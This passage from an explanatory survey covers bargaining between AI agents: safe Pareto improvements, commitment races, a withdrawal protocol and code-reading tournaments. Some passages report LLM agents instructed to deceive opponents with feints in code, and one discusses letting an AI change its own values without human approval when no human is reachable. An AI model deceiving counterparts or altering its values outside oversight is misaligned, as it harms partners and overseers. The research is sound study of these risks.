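With such sets, each player can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each user gets a payoff of at least 1. The argument is that a player can safely add outcomes that improve its own payoff but give the other player no more than that player's lowest efficient payoff (or what that player would have got anyway, if that is higher). Since the other player gains so little from these additions, it has no reason to respond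 by withdrawing outcomes that the first player likes better.

The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish such additions, and that an indifferent player will make them. It also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly, that the players submit them simultaneously, and that the players can vary their actions continuously. Finally, if the agents add outcomes that both like at least as much as the rule's original choice, the rule's new choice must not be worse for either agent.

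The guarantee is useless when applied to the whole disarmament example. One efficient outcome is that A disarms while B keeps everything, so A's lowest efficient payoff is −12, which is worse than the −8 it gets from staying armed. The guarantee becomes useful once the agents have narrowed their bargaining to a few agreements. In the earlier clash between two sensible programs, A held out for an agreement that gave it 2 and B −6, B held out for full disarmament, and both got −8. Each agent's lower payoff from these two agreements is the one it gets by accepting the other's terms, which is 0 for A and −6 for B. The agents can reach exactly those payoffs if A keeps 2.25 units and B keeps 0.75.

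### Checking afterwards whether an agent kept its word

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals require an agent to inspect the other's inner workings to see how it would have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises about visible actions, which anyone can check by watching.

In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement, and the dispute is a game of Chicken. If both claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, their payoffs would be 8 and −1, giving them a larger total of 7 to share. Neither would do this by default, because each country always does better by claiming only the disputed part. They can't simply agree to it either, because each may expect to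 get 5 from the default game, and 7 is not enough to give both that much.

Instead they play a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the countries have promised to follow a particular lottery for each combination of words.

| Words on the two papers | Default payoffs | Payoffs with the token game | Lottery over real actions |
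|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 40% (8, −1), 40% (−1, 8), 20% (2, 2) |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | two-thirds (8, −1), one-third (−1, 8) |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | half (2, 2), half (−10, −10) |

Every default payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4.) Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the countries have the same reasons to write each word as they had to take the corresponding real action. The formula lowers only payoffs above 5, and no default payoff is that high. The countries can use public random numbers to settle the lottery, and each can then see whether the other does what it promised.

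Detecting a breach afterwards is of little use to two strangers unless the breach is penalized. Suppose the lottery tells the first country to accept −1 while the second gets 8. The first country could break its promise by claiming only the disputed part, which would give it 10 and the second −10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or courts could enforce the promises, but agents that meet only once have neither. Since no breach in this example gains more than 11, each agent could instead leave a deposit of more than 11 with an escrow service. The service would need to see only the papers, the lottery and the actions.

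Promises of this kind do not help in every game, and some are hard to find. If the players can only promise to avoid certain actions, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. A fast method exists if they can use token games and lotteries. If all players can also prove what they would have done by default, they can improve safely on any game in which some inefficient outcome remains possible after they remove dominated actions. But proving their default behavior would again require some way to see inside the agents.

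Payments extend the method further. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each player −9. The second player can also concede, which it would never do by default. If it concedes when the first player dares, the first player gets 8 and the second gets 0. By using that outcome and passing some of the 8 to the second player, the players can make every default outcome better for at least one of them and worse for neither. The crash, for example, becomes a lottery worth −2 to each. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were larger and much more common with payments than with earlier methods. Players can find a safe improvement in almost any game if they can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome, but two agents on their own may have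 no such buyer.

### Agreeing on the improvement

Agents may want different improvements. In a variant of the desert dispute, one version of the agreement lets the first country annex the desert peacefully whenever both countries demand it, so the second country prefers the original version. The countries then have to bargain over which version to adopt, which brings back the problem the agreement was meant to soften.

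Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can still gain by accepting whatever improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In the desert dispute, every such improvement replaces the war with something better for both sides. If both players are this compliant, they need another rule to choose between improvements, but that is an easier problem than a clash of demands. The sets of acceptable outcomes in DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs do not require this compliance from either side. However, they guarantee only a minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with conflicting interests can always hold beliefs that leave them with no more than that minimum.

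### Higher demands when failure is cheap

More troublingly, agents may ask for more once failure harms them less. In the disarmament example, suppose A can accept full disarmament, which gives it 0, or hold out for an agreement worth 2. If holding out fails and both stay armed, A gets −8, so it should hold out only if B is more than 80% likely to yield. With the fallback that gives A 0 and B −6, A loses nothing by holding out and should do so if there is any chance that B will yield. The agents could make the fallback slightly worse by having A keep 2.5 units and B keep one, which would give them −0.5 and −6.5. A should then hold out only if B is more than 20% likely to yield, which is still far below the 80% needed without a fallback.

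The same problem can cancel the benefit of a surrogate goal. In the earlier example, the target saves 20 on average but concedes 80% of the time. If the threatener raises its demand by 25 and the target concedes just as often, the target loses everything it saved.

DiGiovanni's agenda suggests two conditions an agent could require of its partner. Participation independence means the partner demands the same as it would have if the agent had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means the partner demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the agent would not take part. Suppose a partner demands 60% of a resource from everyone because it expects most agents to take part, which makes a failed negotiation less harmful, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that this agent would refuse. The partner meets the first condition, because the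 agent's refusal would not have lowered its demand, but fails the second.

If a partner meets the first condition, an agent cannot weaken its bargaining position by taking part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, because each player chooses a default program without seeing the other's choice and the renegotiation clause does not change that program's demands. But the condition does not prevent the 60% demand, which would lead to full-scale conflict with any agent that insists on half and has no clause. Some researchers therefore consider foreknowledge independence important. DiGiovanni thinks the case for it is less clear, and whether agents need it remains open.

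The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 program that uses sets of outcomes. That program offers its fallback to any program with a similar clause, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain harder seems to solve this, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm it formally. This condition would also support the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation, since an agent that bargained harder would lose the fallback. That reasoning works only if agents read each other's programs closely. An agent might fear that a close reading would let the other side manipulate it, and so rely on a crude test, such as whether the other program has such a clause. It might then bargain harder against every program that has one.

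### Which comparison, and which commitment first?

An improvement on the default may still be worse than some other strategy. Suppose that in the earlier threat example, the target loses 50 by conceding. Under its default policy it then loses 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, and a surrogate goal reduces this to 40. If the target could instead commit never to concede, and the threatener learned of this in time, the threatener might not make the threat. This commitment would beat the surrogate goal if the chance of a threatener carrying out the original threat anyway were below 40%. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements.

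One reply is to look for changes that improve any strategy. A renegotiation clause comes close, because an agent can attach it to almost any program, including one that never concedes. Another reply is to decide on the surrogate goal separately, before making any other commitments.

The order matters because the target sets its policy according to what it cares about at the time. If it decides how to respond to surrogate threats before it cares about the surrogate, it will want to refuse them all, since they cannot hurt it. The threatener can foresee this and will keep to the original threat. If the target adopts the surrogate goal first, it will already care about the surrogate when it sets the policy.

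An early decision may therefore rule out surrogate goals permanently. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any human, and describes the added risk of misaligned AI as minimal. That seems optimistic, because the system would have to judge for itself whether a change to its values qualified, and a system with bad values could misuse the exception.

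A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda asked why powerful AI systems would not work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni expects they probably would, but worries that they or their developers might first make a hasty commitment that rules it out. Another reader expected agents with a better decision theory to solve the problem by responding to threats in a way that makes threatening them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that this policy deters only threateners that know about it, and that another agent may already have committed itself expecting a different policy.

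DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument of the 2024 paper does not need simultaneous commitments, but has not checked this precisely. It is also unclear whether each agent must be able to verify exactly how the other would have behaved in other circumstances. A surrogate goal might be easier to make credible than a renegotiation program if agents had to verify only the change of goal.

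Language models may not yet be reliable advisers on these choices. In DiGiovanni's informal experience when CLR published the agenda in April 2026, current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, although they helped with some conceptual tasks. The agenda proposes to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, misjudge other agents' incentives, or treat disputed questions as settled. It also proposes to test the simple remedy of explaining safe Pareto improvements to a model before it bargains.

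## Deciding who commits first, and when

Most of the methods so far assume that the agents choose their programs at the same time, or in an order set by someone else. Two strangers have no starting signal and no one to set the order. Each can commit at any time, and may gain by committing before it knows what the other has done.

Suppose each agent can submit either a flexible program or a stubborn one. The flexible program proposes full disarmament but accepts any agreement that leaves its owner above −8. The stubborn program accepts only an agreement in which its owner keeps two units and the other agent gives up all four. If the other agent refuses, the owner keeps everything.

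| | B is flexible | B is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **A is stubborn** | 2, −6 | −8, −8 |

This is a game of Chicken. If B learns that A has bound itself to the stubborn program, B's best reply is to be flexible and take −6. If neither knows what the other has done, being stubborn is the better choice whenever the other is more than 50% likely to be flexible. A therefore wants B to learn of its commitment early, and B would rather have bound itself before finding out.

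### Why each agent hurries

In a commitment race, each party wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in.

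Which agent commits first depends on how much each knew about the other when it chose, not on the time at which they commit. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without knowing this, A's commitment had no influence on B.

Hurrying also leaves less time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies, and so modify themselves to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to go to war.

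Two such reasonable rules can conflict. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of computing time, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 units for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand a total of about 117 units when only 100 are available.

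People rarely commit so firmly that they can't back out. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made any commitment she liked. An agent that can edit its own code comes much closer to that power. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

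### When both agents demand 60%

Demands can clash without being extreme. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a clash destroys it. Two flexible agents split it equally, and a flexible agent that meets a demand for 60 takes the remaining 40. If A thinks B will be flexible with probability *p*, demanding 60 is worth 60*p* to A, and staying flexible is worth 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Demanding is better if *p* is above 80%. Two agents that are each 85% confident of the other's flexibility will therefore both demand 60 and get nothing, even though each calculated correctly from its mistaken belief.

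The delay matters because an agent that learns of the other's demand in time can still settle for 40. Suppose each agent locks in its demand at a random moment during an hour unless it has already verified the other's, and verification takes 10 minutes. They clash 31% of the time. If both commit within the first 15 minutes instead, they clash 89% of the time. Cutting the delay to one minute would reduce that 89% to 13%.

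*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) gives a reason to expect even larger demands. In its model, players can commit to a share at a small cost or stay flexible, and a flexible player accepts whatever the other leaves, even if that is nothing. Instead of demanding 60, a player could demand all 100 with probability 60% and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, this earns an average of 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, compared with 60. Against an opponent that demands 60, it earns an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16, compared with nothing. So in the one-shot version, nobody commits to less than the whole.

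Patient players can do much better in Pei's repeated version, where each division becomes the default for the next and they can commit to equal shares almost all the time. Two agents that meet once have no next division to protect. However, a real agent would probably refuse an offer of nothing, which would make demanding everything less attractive.

### Why looking first can be costly

B could avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own, but DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, explains why B might decline. Suppose A registers its program on a server that records who has read it. An agent that reads the program before committing probably intends to adapt to it, so A has a reason to add a clause that demands 60% if B read the program first and 50% otherwise. B can foresee such a clause. Reading first would remove the risk of conflict but probably leave B with 40%,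 while committing without reading might get it 50% or more.

B might instead commit blindly to a program that backs down only when necessary, by demanding 60% but accepting 40% if the demands clash. This has the same weakness. Once A can read that program, or expects B to use one like it, A does best to demand 60%, and B gets 40% every time. If B's program accepted whatever was left after a clash, A could demand 99%.

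The renegotiation programs described earlier avoid this trap, because an agent that raised its demands in response to the renegotiation clause would disqualify itself from the better outcome.

### A model of bargaining without equilibrium

DiGiovanni's 2026 model, whose definition of commitment earlier sections used, centers on a time *T*, the first moment when both agents know which single program each has committed to. After *T*, the agents bargain through their programs, reporting their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They then either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands and turn to their fallback plans. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's would eventually accept. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if refused.

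Before *T*, the agents decide what they will bring to the bargaining. They can commit, learn about each other, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. *T* depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so nobody sets it from outside.

An agent can make a partial commitment before *T*. DiGiovanni's examples are delegating to a successor that follows a particular decision theory and writing strong norms of impartiality into a document that others can audit. A surrogate goal is also a partial commitment, and it may have to come before any other commitment. Partial commitments let an agent settle some things early and decide its exact demands later, once it has thought longer or learned to make more complex commitments.

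Agents can also open and close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it is committed to that program. B might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if it expects A to learn of the demand and give way. By closing its channel until its program is ready, A shows B that an early demand would not influence A. But B may close its channel for the same reason, and then neither agent will find out about a conflict between their commitments in time to prevent it.

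The model does not assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. To play one reliably, each agent would need to predict the other's program fairly well, and gathering the information to do so may weaken its bargaining position. For example, an agent that learns enough to make the best reply to a stubborn program ends up with a payoff of −6.

DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents could forecast each other from past behaviour, since a partner's earlier choices probably came from lower-stakes encounters and from beliefs it has since revised. Agents also can't rely on asking what they would do in the other's place, because many ways of reasoning are free of obvious mistakes yet lead to different demands.

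It is fair to criticize program equilibrium as a forecast, since the folk theorems don't explain how strangers would settle on the same agreement. But without the assumption that they do, the model predicts very little until somebody specifies what the agents believe. It also leaves out false commitments and private information, both of which would matter to agents with hidden threats.

### Taking back a hasty commitment

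The Boomerang protocol is meant to make commitment races less dangerous by giving agents time to withdraw. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system that timestamps them, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed tentative period. Nobody can shorten this period, because otherwise agents would race to end it.

Before its period ends, an agent must submit a hash of its final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The hash does not reveal the decision but lets anyone check it later. The agent adds random characters to the decision before hashing it so that others cannot find it by testing likely answers. It reveals the decision after the period ends. Anyone who discovers the decision earlier can cancel the commitment, so an agent that told its opponent "I will not withdraw" would probably lose it.

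An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's tentative period ends first. For example, suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. Each gets −100 if both dare, 10 for daring alone and −20 for swerving. The tentative period is one minute, and they would collide in three minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A publishes a commitment to dare, which will bind at 1:01 |
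| 0:02 | B has not yet seen this and publishes the same commitment, which will bind at 1:02 |
| 0:53 | B submits the hash of "I withdraw if A does not" |
| 0:55 | A submits the hash of "I do not withdraw" |
| 1:04 | B reveals its decision |
| 1:07 | A reveals its decision, and the system withdraws B's commitment |

A gets 10 and B gets −20. Without the protocol, both would have been bound from the start and got −100.

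B's conditional decision is also its safest choice. If A keeps its commitment, B gets −20 by withdrawing and −100 by daring. If A withdraws, B's commitment stands and B gets 10 either way. Since A can neither see B's decision nor make its own depend on it, B gains nothing by deciding to dare whatever A does. A can work this out and keep its commitment.

The outcome is still poor, because both drivers chose their commitments in the first two seconds. They can improve on it with a further rule: an agent can let another agent's earlier commitment depend on its own later one, and the other agent may accept or refuse. Suppose that at 0:37 B offers a new commitment: if A withdraws, both will stop, and B will declare A the braver driver and pay it 1. A would get 11 and B −1. A must decide at 1:01, before B's new commitment binds at 1:37, so A would ordinarily have to trust B. Under the extra rule,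 A can make its withdrawal conditional on B keeping the new commitment. B then has a strong reason to keep it, since otherwise A's commitment to dare would stand and B would get −20.

A could also refuse and wait for a better offer, because B would gain from any deal in which it gave up less than 20. If A refuses a late offer, B may not have time to make another, so the protocol would need a deadline for offers and refusals.

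### Where the protocol can fail

Agents still race under the protocol because whoever publishes first gets the better position. However, B loses 20 rather than 100 if it publishes second. The tentative period also gives the agents time to notice when two complicated commitments clash, which may not be obvious at first.

Agents can escape the shared system's rules by making commitments outside it. If B has already bound itself this way, the system can't reverse it. This is especially serious for agents that can edit themselves, because an irreversible edit is one such commitment. The protocol needs commitments inside the system to be easier to make or more believable than those outside. Two strangers can't rely on a large community, which might achieve this by penalising agents that commit outside the system, although each member would prefer to leave the penalising to others.

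A trusted proxy creates another loophole. B could announce publicly that it will never withdraw, then hand its credentials to a proxy that is known to follow instructions. The proxy adds the random characters, submits the hash and keeps the characters secret, so nobody can cancel B's commitment. If A trusts the proxy, A believes B's announcement long before the period ends.

The agents also have to agree on which of them published first. If each thinks it did, each will expect the other to withdraw, and both may end with −100. The shared system can give an official time, but when two commitments arrive a few milliseconds apart, the order may depend on which agent has the faster connection. Whoever keeps the official record could also sell first place. The system could treat near-simultaneous commitments as a tie and settle it by lottery, provided both agents trusted the lottery.

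### Exchanging code and keys

Agents that have agreed on everything still have to hand over their programs, or the keys that disable their threats, and one may receive the other's first. If A sends its keys and B disables A's four units without sending anything back, A is left with −12.

Programs are easier to exchange than keys. Each agent can first send a hash of its program, so that neither can change its program after reading the other's, and then both reveal their programs. If B reads A's program and refuses to reveal its own, A's program stays armed and A gets −8, as it would have without a deal. However, B still learns whatever A's code contains, and a hash does not prove that an agent will run the hashed program.

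The agents can exchange keys by gradual release, sending them in small parts and checking each part as it arrives. Suppose each key is 128 bits long and they swap one bit at a time. If B stops after sending 100 bits and receiving 101, it has 27 bits left to guess and A has 28. This gives B only a small advantage, since A needs about twice as many attempts. Withholding the last bit would achieve almost nothing, because A could try both values. Gradual release can therefore avoid the unravelling that ruins a step-by-step exchange of threats.

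This protection depends on the agents having similar computing power. Suppose A can test a million keys a second and B a billion. If B stops with 40 bits left, it can find A's key within about 18 minutes, while A may need almost 13 days to find B's. In an encounter that lasts an hour, B would disarm A and keep its own threats. The agents also need a way to check each bit, or B could send false ones.

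### Why no exchange between two parties is perfectly fair

A result about coin tossing shows that better cryptography cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose A and B want to toss a coin over a network. A chooses 0 or 1 and sends a hash of its choice combined with random characters. B then announces its own 0 or 1, and A reveals its choice. The result is heads if the numbers match.

A learns the result before B does. If A wants heads and sees tails, it can disconnect without revealing its number. If B then tosses its own coin, heads comes up half the time, so A gets heads with probability ¾. B could count a disconnection as a loss for A, but an honest A might also disconnect by accident, and B might not know which result A wanted.

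Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that every two-party protocol has some weakness of this kind. If honest parties always agree on the result, then in any protocol with *r* rounds, one party can shift the chance of heads or tails by at least

1/(8*r* + 2).

The proof is based on what each party would output if the other quit at a given point. Before the parties exchange any messages, these default results are independent, so they agree only by chance. By the end they always agree, so at some point in between, one party's default must become better at predicting the other's. A party can therefore follow the protocol honestly up to that point, calculate its own default, and quit either now or one message later, depending on whether it likes the result. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 such ways to cheat and shows that their average effect is at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so at least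 one must have an effect that large. None requires more than ordinary computing power.

Cleve's bound applies to fair exchange because a perfectly fair exchange would produce a perfectly fair coin. Each party would choose a random bit and commit to it with a hash, and the two would then swap bits so that either both received the other's or neither did. If the swap succeeded, they would compare the bits to get the result of the coin toss. If it failed, the honest party would toss its own coin, and the cheat would have learned nothing to help it decide whether to make the swap fail. No two-party protocol can produce a perfectly fair coin, so none can guarantee a perfectly fair exchange.

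However, the unfairness can be very small. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) gives an *r*-round protocol with a bias of at most 1/(4*r* − *c*), where *c* is a constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Earlier protocols had a bias of about 1/√*r*. The new protocol relies on a round that neither party can identify. The messages reveal nothing about the result until that round, and quitting after it is useless.

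With 100 rounds, the new protocol limits the bias to roughly 0.25%. If two agents toss for the stubborn role, where winning is worth 2 and losing −6, a cheat gains about 0.02 from that bias. Two agents in the disarmament example could tolerate a much larger bias. Suppose a dishonest agent can make a key exchange end in its favour with probability *e*, and otherwise both stay armed. The dishonest agent averages 4*e* − 8(1 − *e*), which is below the honest payoff of 0 as long as *e* is less than 2/3. An honest agent that meets such a cheat averages −8 − 4*e*, or −8.04 if *e* is 1%. Cleve likewise thought a bias that shrinks with more rounds was good enough for exchanging secrets.

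Those figures may not apply to every exchange. Moran and colleagues report that some calculations with very long inputs and outputs have no protocol with a comparable guarantee. This limitation could affect exchanges of cryptographic keys, which are long.

A trusted third party can make the exchange completely fair. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous parties that want to reveal their identities at the same time. The third party collects their signed identity cards and forwards them only when it has both. To reduce the third party's work, the two can deal with each other directly and call on it only if something goes wrong.

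This third party needs much less power than a court, since it only has to hold and forward messages. But it could read the code, favour one side or lose its connection at a bad moment. An enclave could do the job instead, though it would have the weaknesses of attestation. Simultaneous delivery also does nothing to make the agents' demands compatible, so both could still demand 60%.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

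Many people doubt that very intelligent agents would destroy something they both want. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that the time pressure is largely imaginary. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, not before the other makes it, so it can think for as long as it likes before looking. After enough thought, two such agents would probably each demand close to half of what they both want.

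The essay adds a rule that makes small mistakes cheap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), which gives *x* = 47.

If the two demands overlap by two points, the pair loses six points instead of everything. Without the second penalty, a side that demanded 70% would still keep its 49% after a clash, and would lose nothing by trying.

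Under the same rule, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%. This is better than getting nothing, but it makes demanding 60% more attractive. In the earlier example, an agent had to be more than 80% confident that the other was flexible before it demanded 60%. If a clash leaves it with 20%, it needs to be only 67% confident.

Within days, the author found what might be a fatal flaw in the essay's main argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy that makes it yield to any opponent that became immovable without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, since the exception doesn't encourage anyone to become immovable. But if agents generally added it, those that rushed into stubborn commitments would win. The author still thought that graded penalties might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

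Another proposal is for each agent to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If half is fair and B demands 60%, A accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. B then averages slightly less than 50% (60% × 5/6), so it gains nothing by demanding more than half, and the two agents usually avoid a fight.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that this solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the same policy. But they may have to bargain before they are very good at it, and even agents with the same decision theory can model a situation differently or notice different evidence. The second is that B will observe A's policy and choose the best reply to it. But A, fearing exploitation,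 did not choose its own policy that way, and B may have the same fear.

Some decision theorists hope that agents could avoid the race by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, before receiving information that weakens its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes only because it overlooked another reasonable idea of fairness. But two updateless agents would both ignore each other's demands, so they would be back in a game of Chicken where both move at once. Each would still have a reason to dare if it expected the other to swerve.

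DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more partners will accept fair demands than unfair ones. That seems plausible when an equal division is obvious, as it is for two agents with four units of threat each. It is less reassuring when their arsenals differ, because the agents may each think carefully in private and still disagree about what an equal deal is.

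## Testing the arrangement with programs and language models

In 2013 members of the forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran the opponent against a program that always cooperates, then made the same move the opponent had made. The organiser received 21 entries, and each pair met once. If both programs defected, each got one point, and a program that ran out of time got nothing.

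The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39 points. Luck mattered a great deal, since three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the three cooperating entries had almost identical averages and the original winner fell to third.

The new leader had defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators. It also waited nine seconds before answering, so that programs simulating it might run out of time. The runner-up was supposed to simulate its opponents and copy them, but in the original tournament it defected every time. Its author had expected it to meet and cooperate with more programs of the same kind.

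Reading code had little value in that field. Analysing an arbitrary stranger's program is difficult, and it is useful only if some opponents reward a program for what they find in its code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes the 2013 attempts at analysis as a thorough failure.

In 2014, a second tournament added a safe, built-in way for each program to run its opponent, and each pair now played 100 turns. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points a turn, and defecting against a cooperator earned 5. Eleven programs competed by elimination, and the organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

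In 963 of those runs, the same three programs tied for first place. Each simulated its opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and otherwise defected. The most elaborate entry, with nearly 500 lines of code, never survived the first round. Simulation worked better here than in 2013, but the 100 turns also let a program punish a defection on a later turn. Another program won 32 runs by defecting just before the end, when little time remained for punishment.

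### Language models as readers and programmers

A language model can often predict what a program will do, even if the programmer didn't design it to be analyzed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string.

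This accuracy might not carry over to the disarmament example, because nobody wrote these 239 strategies to mislead a reader, and a cheat would choose the disguise most likely to work. If it did carry over, it would be enough. An agent that misjudged 16% of honest programs and 16% of disguised defectors would catch 84% of the defectors, and deterrence would require catching only 44%.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-turn game. A program could examine its opponent's code. Before writing a new program, an agent could also read the one its opponent had used in the previous round.

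One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, two players collected coins on a grid. A player earned 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and lost 2 when the opponent took a coin of that colour. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each experiment ten times.

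The agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints in their code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures, so they were not easy to exploit. This is encouraging, but an agent that cheated in one round had to face the same opponent in the next, and the opponent could by then have read the program that cheated. Agents that meet only once don't have this reason to hold back from deception.

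Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to improve two agents' programs in turn. The model read one agent's program, wrote a program for the other agent in response, and revised it after seeing its score and any errors. The finished program did not itself read the opponent's code.

In three simple games where both agents always received the same payoff, they reached the best outcome almost immediately. One of these games is hard for agents that have to guess what the other will do, because both get 11 if they both choose the first option, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Agents that can read each other's programs don't have to guess. The agents did less well in a game where they had to gather food together. Their results varied widely and got worse in the later stages, so the procedure kept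 the best pair of programs it had found. Since the agents never had anything to gain by cheating, the experiment tests whether reading helps with coordination but does not test trust.

### Written strategies and a neutral judge

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of programs. In his game, the first player decides whether to split 60 units equally with the second or take them all. Each player publishes a short strategy, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy with itself.

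A player that receives *v* units has a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each pair meets in both roles, which makes the whole encounter a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of about 7.55, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43. The table shows the three highest scores and the two lowest.

| Strategy | What it does with the 60 units | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
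| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, except those that are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treats the recipient as the recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.4 |

In this game, the recipient of a share gains about five times what the giver loses. The ratio in the disarmament example is three. Glass varied the ratio and found that conditional strategies prevailed whenever it was above one.

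The judge also resolves an ambiguity in Mirror's rule, which "both share" and "both take" fit equally well when Mirror meets itself. Two FairBots avoid this ambiguity through Löb's theorem. For Mirror, the judge chose sharing, apparently because it assumed that Mirror's author meant the rule to be friendly. If two agents used separate judges, both judges would need to interpret such rules the same way. This may not be difficult, since two other models agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. One model's safety filter wrongly flagged Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity risk, so a substitute judged eight of the rounds.

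Cooperation coalition and Chivalry would both disarm for a reciprocating partner, but they punish each other over how to treat a third player. Cooperation coalition takes everything from Generous, because unconditional sharers help defectors prosper. Chivalry protects players like Generous, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return.

Glass's players could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the judge carried out whatever they published. The tournament therefore tests conditional cooperation with verification already solved.

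### Proving the outcomes by computer

Duclaux and colleagues proved how each of their programs behaves, so they did not need a judge. Their theory takes up about 159,000 lines in the proof checker Lean. Language models wrote most of it over about two months, following the researchers' definitions and design. This suggests that an agent could also have a model write the proof that its program disarms.

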